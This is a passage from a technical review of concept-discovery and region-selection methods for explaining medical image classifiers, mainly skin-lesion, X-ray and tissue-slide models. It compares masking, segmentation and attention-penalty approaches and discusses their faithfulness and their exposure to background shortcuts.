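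Qin and colleagues argue that weighting produces more coherent concepts. The basaloid and keratinising concepts separated the two groups of slides more clearly when tiles with high attention counted for more. Some of this improvement is expected, since the model had learned its attention by separating the same two groups. The comparison also kept the concepts fixed and changed only how much each tile counted, so it doesn't show that weighted clustering finds better concepts.

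The AUCs also don't show that the concepts are faithful to the model. The researchers used the true HPV status of the training slides, not the model's predictions, to choose which concepts indicated HPV. They then compared overall measures such as accuracy and AUC, but two classifiers can match on these and still disagree about individual patients. Hiding the tiles of one concept and running the slide model again would be a more direct test.

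### Giving the background its own concept

Concept discovery without a filter can also put the background in its own concept. Sizikova, Vendrow and colleagues (2022) did this for chest X-rays and skin photographs in *Interpretability of Automatic Infectious Disease Classification Analysis with Concept Discovery*. Their method treats the features at each position in the image as a non-negative mixture of a few topics, then maps each topic.

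A tuberculosis classifier with an accuracy of 98.4% yielded three topics. The first covered the upper lungs, which a doctor described as the area used most in diagnosis. The second covered the lower lungs and the centre of the chest, which are sometimes involved. The third covered the area outside the lungs, which the doctor considered unrelated to the disease.

The background therefore took up one of only three topics, but it could still be inspected. The doctor's comment is about medicine and doesn't establish whether the classifier ignores that area. The topics have no importance scores, and the X-rays came from several collections, so features outside the lungs could have revealed which collection an image came from, as in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies. Altering the third topic's region and running the classifier again would test whether the classifier uses it. On a tissue slide,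 a doctor could not dismiss the stroma so easily.

Before training, the researchers cropped each photograph of monkeypox or a similar-looking condition to the skin lesions, which removed most of the background, including clothing, jewellery and tattoos. The topics centred on the lesions in typical monkeypox cases but were scattered in the images the classifier got wrong.

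## Skin lesions and newer methods: choosing regions without a class heatmap

A pigmented skin lesion usually stands out from the skin around it, so its outline can serve as an alternative to a class heatmap. A researcher might want an alternative because class heatmaps can miss the lesion. In *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, Donde (2026) trained Inception-V3 to recognise melanoma, and one person judged by eye where three attribution methods placed the classifier's evidence in 40 images. Grad-CAM largely missed the lesion in 17 images, compared with 11 for RISE and 4 for Sobol', which both alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. All three methods explained the same classifier, so some of Grad-CAM's misses are probably errors in the heatmap rather than signs that the classifier relied on the background.

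Researchers have instead taken regions from lesion outlines, from the classifier's feature maps and from general segmentation models.

### Deleting everything outside the lesion

*Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image and Its Application to Skin Lesion* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2023) presents a classifier that predicts eight named concepts before it predicts melanoma. The concepts are signs that dermatologists look for, such as an atypical pigment network or a blue-white veil.

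They trained a segmentation network, DeepLabV3, on the lesion outlines for HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified skin photographs. The network outlines the lesion in each new image, and the method sets every pixel outside the outline to zero. New images need no hand-drawn outline, but the training images need labels for the concepts they contain.

The classifier has one feature map per concept. It averages each map and passes the averages to a linear layer, so each concept contributes an exact share of the class score. To keep the maps on the lesion, the researchers added a penalty called the coherence loss to the training objective. Let *A_k(i)* be the value of concept *k*'s map at position *i*, and let *M(i)* be 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the published penalty is:

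$$L_c=\sum_k\left(1-\frac{2\sum_i A_k(i)\,M(i)}{\sum_i A_k(i)\;\sum_i M(i)}\right)$$

The ordinary Dice score adds the two totals in the denominator, but this version multiplies them. The fraction is therefore twice the share of the map's response inside the lesion, divided by the lesion's area. If 80% of the response is inside a lesion of 8 cells, the penalty is 0.80, and moving the rest inside lowers it to 0.75. For a lesion of 16 cells, the same correction lowers the penalty only from 0.90 to 0.875, so the incentive is weaker for larger lesions.

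The table shows accuracy in percent on 320 test images from Derm7pt, a collection of moles and melanomas. The ordinary classifiers have no concept layer.

| Network | Classifier | Whole image | Automatic mask | Hand-drawn mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEResNeXt | Ordinary | 73.1 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| SEResNeXt | Concepts | 80.4 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | Ordinary | 79.9 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| DenseNet-201 | Concepts | 82.0 | 85.7 | 83.6 |
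| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 76.2 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-101 | Concepts | 82.6 | 83.8 | 82.3 |

Automatic masks raised the concept classifiers' accuracy by one to four percentage points. Hand-drawn masks helped less, and with ResNet-101 they didn't help at all. If the gain came only from removing the background, hand-drawn masks should have worked at least as well. But Patrício and colleagues drew the Derm7pt masks themselves, and these may not have been more accurate than the automatic ones. One percentage point is also only about three images.

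With DenseNet-201 and automatic masks, the concept classifier's overall accuracy hides a serious weakness in detecting melanoma. It recognised 97% of the moles but only 57% of the melanomas. Answering "mole" every time would have given an accuracy of 68%.

The extra training terms changed the maps but barely changed accuracy, which was 85.6% with the classification objective alone and 85.7% with all the terms. In a few example images, masking alone left some response outside the lesion, and the coherence loss moved it inside. Since the training objective rewards maps that respond inside the lesion, such maps are weak evidence that the classifier finds each sign in the right place. An atypical network may occupy one edge of a lesion, but the penalty is the same wherever in the lesion the map responds.

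### Whether the surrounding skin matters

In a larger study, *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation on the Performance of Dermatoscopic Image*, Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 2,150 images and tested them on 600, using lesion outlines in several ways. Blacking out all the background significantly worsened classification overall. No use of the outlines significantly improved melanoma detection. Cropping to a box 1.4 times the lesion's width and height, which kept some of the surrounding skin, improved detection of seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth.

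The skin around a lesion can contain signs of disease. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists redness, nearby pigment, local contrast and the transition from the lesion's border to normal skin. In *Learning To Focus*, Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate seven kinds of lesion in HAM10000. Setting the background to zero also lowered accuracy in their tests, by 7.1 percentage points with a ResNet, 2.2 with an EfficientNet and 1.0 with a DenseNet.

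Dataset size may explain the conflict with Patrício and colleagues' results. They had only 827 images from Derm7pt and 200 from a second collection, and a classifier trained on so few images may learn more accidental patterns from the background. The masks also differed, since Hossain and colleagues took theirs from a general medical segmentation model that sometimes failed on lesions with hairs, ruler marks or faint borders.

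The background also contains shortcuts. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images with the lesion hidden. In the most severe version, a black square of 250 × 250 pixels covered about 70% of each image. The networks still did much better than chance, even when trained on one collection and tested on another. The researchers suspect that the networks relied on artefacts such as dark corners, marker ink, gel bubbles and rulers.

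The square did not remove every medical clue. Bissoto and colleagues enlarged it when a lesion was too big to fit, so the size of the largest lesions was still visible. Retrained networks may also use features that an ordinary skin classifier ignores.

A lesion mask removes both the surrounding redness and the ruler. Patrício and colleagues trained their classifier on masked images, so it cannot use either. As with cropped X-rays, the mask could hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut if a researcher applied it only when explaining an existing classifier.

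### Masks for individual concepts

A lesion often contains several concepts in different places, and one outline cannot separate them. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) uses a separate mask for each concept. One network learns to recognise concepts from image-level labels, and its class activation map for a concept such as "blue-white veil" provides the mask. This map is calculated in the same way as a diagnosis heatmap, but it shows evidence for a visible sign and comes from a different network.

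The masks help train a second network, which makes the diagnosis. A whitening step in this network makes the channels uncorrelated. A rotation then aligns each chosen axis of the feature space with one concept. To find the rotation, the method averages the features inside each concept's mask. It applies the mask to feature maps, so it adds no black pixels to the image.

Hou and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the region. The table shows AUCs, in percent, for diagnosis and for detecting the concepts on Derm7pt.

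| Region used to learn the concepts | Diagnosis | Concept detection |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded concept mask | 88.60 | 77.40 |
| Soft concept map | 88.13 | 76.23 |
| Lesion mask | 87.94 | 75.55 |
| Random map | 87.78 | 75.93 |
| Blurred spot at the centre | 87.16 | 74.92 |
| Whole image | 86.96 | 74.79 |

The thresholded mask came first on both measures, but the random map did almost as well as the lesion mask for diagnosis and slightly better for concept detection. Hou and colleagues suggest that random maps help by varying the training data. Whatever the reason, most of the lesion mask's advantage over the whole image cannot come from marking the lesion. The concept mask's lead over the random map, 0.8 points for diagnosis and 1.5 for concept detection, is a better estimate of how much the location adds.

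They also varied the threshold, which Ge and colleagues did not report doing for the original filter. The maps run from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Diagnosis | Concept detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.95 | 74.79 |
| 0.2 | 87.68 | 77.12 |
| 0.5 | 88.60 | 77.40 |
| 0.6 | 88.44 | 77.21 |
| 0.8 | 88.63 | 76.52 |
| 1.0 | 87.92 | 76.03 |

Hou and colleagues explain that a low threshold includes irrelevant tissue and a high one discards part of the concept. The best threshold depends on the goal, since 0.8 was marginally best for diagnosis and 0.5 for concept detection. The last row, with a threshold of 1, is odd because the published rule keeps only values above the threshold and no value exceeds 1, so the mask should be empty. Presumably the code kept the single highest point.

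These thresholds affect how a new classifier learns, so the best values may not be the best for a filter applied to a classifier that is already trained. The new classifier had a diagnostic AUC of 88.60, slightly below the 89.48 of an ordinary ResNet.

### Cropping where the feature maps respond

Concept labels are expensive, and many hospitals already have a classifier that they want to explain. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, developed a method for this case that needs only images of the class. Activation-Based Concepts, as they call it, chooses regions in four steps:

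1. For each image, it groups similar feature maps from the last convolutional layer and averages each group. This gives three to eight cluster maps per image.
2. It runs SLIC at three resolutions on each cluster map, whereas ACE runs it on the image itself.
3. It marks the highest 5% of values in the cluster map and selects the one segment that best captures them without including much inactive area.
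4. It crops a rectangle around that segment from the original image. The network can process rectangles of any size, so the method needs neither padding nor stretching.

The method then averages each patch's features over all positions and applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes every patch as a sum of a few shared directions, with no negative amounts. For example, if two directions are (2, 1) and (0, 3), a patch with features (4, 5) is twice the first plus once the second. Each direction becomes a concept, represented by the 50 patches with the largest amounts of it. The method then drops concepts whose patches are too dissimilar and optionally merges concepts that are nearly the same. Bianchi and colleagues obtained 4 to 12 concepts per class.

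The cropping step doesn't use a class gradient, so it doesn't guarantee a high concept score the way a Grad-CAM threshold can. Strong activation also doesn't establish that the network uses an area, although Bianchi and colleagues describe the method as ignoring unused areas. Suppose three groups of feature maps respond equally strongly to pigment, a ruler and smooth skin, and their weights for "melanoma" are 2, 0 and −1. Activation-Based Concepts can crop all three, although the ruler has no effect on the score. A Grad-CAM filter would keep only the pigment. The new method therefore preserves evidence against the diagnosis, such as the smooth skin, but it also keeps some irrelevant regions, such as the ruler, that a later scoring step has to identify.

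Small lesions remain difficult because the highest 5% of pixels in a 224 × 224 image cover about 2,500 pixels, 25 times the area of a 10 × 10 nodule. Averaging can also dilute a feature that appears in only one map of a large group. Because the method takes one segment from each cluster map, it may crop only one of two similar lesions in an image.

The researchers tested their method on three networks trained on ImageNet, not on medical images. In a matching game, 216 people saw an example patch and chose which of three groups of five patches showed the same concept. They scored 94.91% with Activation-Based Concepts and 69.33% with CRAFT, the earlier method that crops random squares. CRAFT returned its default of ten concepts per class, some of which overlapped. Activation-Based Concepts merges similar concepts, which makes the right answer easier to find, so part of the gap may come from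 merging rather than from better crops.

The game measures coherence. To test faithfulness, Bianchi and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images from ten classes and removed concepts in order of importance. For each concept, they set the pixels in the top 5% of its map to zero. The class score fell by similar amounts with both methods. The clearest difference was that removing the top concept lowered the score more with Activation-Based Concepts than with CRAFT. They report these results only as curves and describe the fidelity of the two methods as "comparable". Choosing crops by activation therefore made the concepts much easier to recognise, but there is little evidence that it made them more faithful.

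A medical test would also need enough images. Bianchi and colleagues used 500 per class, while one of the two collections that Patrício and colleagues used had only 200 in total.

### Segmenting first and masking inside the network

*Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* proposes HU-MCD, which uses SAM to choose regions. SAM divides 400 images of a class into its finest available masks, and HU-MCD keeps every mask that covers at least 1% of the image. It then groups the resulting segments into concepts by the classifier's features, so the classifier affects the concepts but not the outlines of the segments.

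To obtain those features, HU-MCD has to run the classifier on one irregular segment at a time. It adapts a technique that Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) developed in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* to avoid the effects of filling the masked area with black or grey. For example, scattered black squares can make an ImageNet classifier predict "maze" or "crossword".

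Their technique discards hidden values inside the network. It also extends the visible area slightly before each convolution, copying averages of neighbouring values across the edge to avoid an abrupt border. At the final averaging layer, it divides by the visible area instead of the whole area, so that a feature's average isn't lowered just because the region is small. If a feature has the value 8 in a quarter of the positions and the rest are hidden, an ordinary average would be 2, but the corrected one is 8. With half of each image removed in small patches, a ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly.

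HU-MCD skips the blending in the first layer because it could erase the shape of a small object such as a tyre. For masks larger than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks the visible area so that the narrow band of surroundings reaching the first layer doesn't reveal the outline of a hidden object.

The scoring step also accounts for what the concepts leave out. Each concept is a set of directions in feature space, and HU-MCD splits an image's feature vector *φ* into one part per concept and a remainder. With a linear final layer of weights *w*, and leaving out any constant, the class score splits in the same way:

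$$w\cdot\phi=\sum_c w\cdot\phi_c+w\cdot\phi_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose the features are (3, 1, 2), the weights are (1, 2, −1), and two concepts cover the first two dimensions. The concepts contribute 3 and 2, and the remainder contributes −2. The score is 3, but a reader who saw only the concepts would estimate it as 5. A heatmap filter has no such remainder, so a reader has no comparable sign that it has discarded important evidence. However, HU-MCD doesn't show what the remainder looks like.

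The faithfulness tests used a ResNet-50 and 500 ImageNet images from ten classes. Removing HU-MCD's concepts in order of importance lowered accuracy faster than removing those of ACE or MCD, the method by Vielhaben and colleagues that HU-MCD extends. When concepts were instead revealed one at a time on a hidden image, HU-MCD restored accuracy better than ACE, which did little better than random order. Its lead over MCD was narrower here, and at some points the two were about equal. The paper gives these results only as curves. ACE is at a disadvantage, as in the earlier comparison with MCD, because it ranks concepts only once per class.

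People also found HU-MCD's concepts easier to recognise. Forty-one participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 70.24% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.93% with ACE and 31.22% with MCD.

Like Activation-Based Concepts, HU-MCD has been tested this way only on photographs, and two of its choices could cause trouble in medicine. The 1% limit is about 500 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, so HU-MCD would discard a correct outline of the 10 × 10 nodule. *ConceptScope*, which presents a rival method, points out that HU-MCD struggles with textures and colours. A blue-white veil is a colour within a lesion, and a pigment network is a texture, so SAM may outline the lesion without separating either feature from the rest of it. For ultrasound, a researcher would probably need a medical version such as SAM-Med2D.

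### Training the classifier to use anatomy

Hossain and colleagues changed the classifier instead of the way concepts are chosen. Their method, Locus, gives a text prompt such as "lungs" or "tumor lesion" to a medical segmentation model, which outlines the anatomy in each training image. During training, it calculates the average Grad-CAM value inside the outline, *A_in*, and outside it, *A_out*. It then adds a penalty to the objective:

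$$R=\max(0,\;A_{\text{out}}-A_{\text{in}})$$

The penalty leaves the image unchanged. It is 0.2 when the averages are 0.6 outside and 0.4 inside, and zero when those values are swapped, so the classifier can still use some of the surroundings.

On HAM10000, Locus raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Across six datasets and three networks, it had the highest accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons. Deleting the background was less reliable, as it helped with bone tumours but lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 7.2 points on tissue slides. A separate test on breast ultrasound is less convincing. Accuracy was 86.7% without the penalty and varied between 85.7% and 87.8% as its strength changed, with no clear trend. These figures fit a test set of 98 images, where one image changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

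The penalty can miss a small shortcut because it compares averages. Suppose the lungs cover 15,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 X-ray and have an average heatmap value of 0.05. A marker of 32 × 32 pixels has a value of 1, and the rest of the background has a value of 0. The average outside the lungs is 0.03, so there is no penalty, even though the marker's value is twenty times the lungs' average.

An earlier study also gives reason for caution about moving heatmaps onto anatomy. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays in which the direction of the beam predicted the diagnosis, then reversed that relationship in the test images. They compared several ways of discouraging the classifiers from using regions outside radiologists' boxes, and measured the overlap (IoU) between these boxes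 and maps from integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients as an image changes from black to its full brightness.

| Training | AUC | IoU with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalise gradients outside the box | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Make features match those of an image with a scrambled background | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The classifier with the best AUC had the worst overlap. The gradient penalty, the method closest to Locus, gave the best overlap but an AUC no better than chance. In a similar test on enlarged hearts, both methods improved AUC and overlap, so the relationship is inconsistent. Viviano and colleagues add that none of their methods removes shortcuts inside the mask.

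The penalty in Locus training rewards Grad-CAM maps that stay on the lesion, so such a map is no longer independent evidence that the classifier uses the lesion. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the more basic difficulty of deciding what the prompt should name. For a tumour slide, it is unclear whether "tumor" should include the surrounding tissue.

### Comparing the sources of the region

| Method | Source of the region | Annotation needed | Is the region independent of the classifier? | What it can hide |
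|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion mask of Patrício and colleagues | Segmentation network trained on lesion outlines | Outlines from another collection, concept labels and diagnoses | Yes | Signs in the surrounding skin, and background shortcuts if applied to an existing classifier |
| Activation-Based Concepts | Clusters of the classifier's feature maps | Images of each class | No | Small or weakly active features, and repeated features in one image |
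| HU-MCD | SAM's outlines | Images of each class | Yes, but the grouping into concepts uses the classifier's features | Regions under 1% of the image, and colours or textures without a clear outline |
| Locus | Medical segmentation model with a text prompt | Diagnoses and a suitable prompt | Yes, but the mask then shapes the classifier | Small bright shortcuts outside the anatomy, and any shortcut inside it |

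Only Activation-Based Concepts and HU-MCD can explain a classifier that a hospital already uses, because the other two methods produce a new one.

The published results do not show which of the two methods works better on existing classifiers, because participants chose among three groups in one study and five in the other, and the studies compared the methods with different alternatives. A planted shortcut would allow a direct comparison, as the red square did for ACE on tissue slides. A researcher could add a ruler to most of the melanoma images in a training set, confirm that removing it changes the trained classifier's predictions, and then run both methods and a Grad-CAM filter on that classifier. Varying the ruler's size would show how small a shortcut each method can find.
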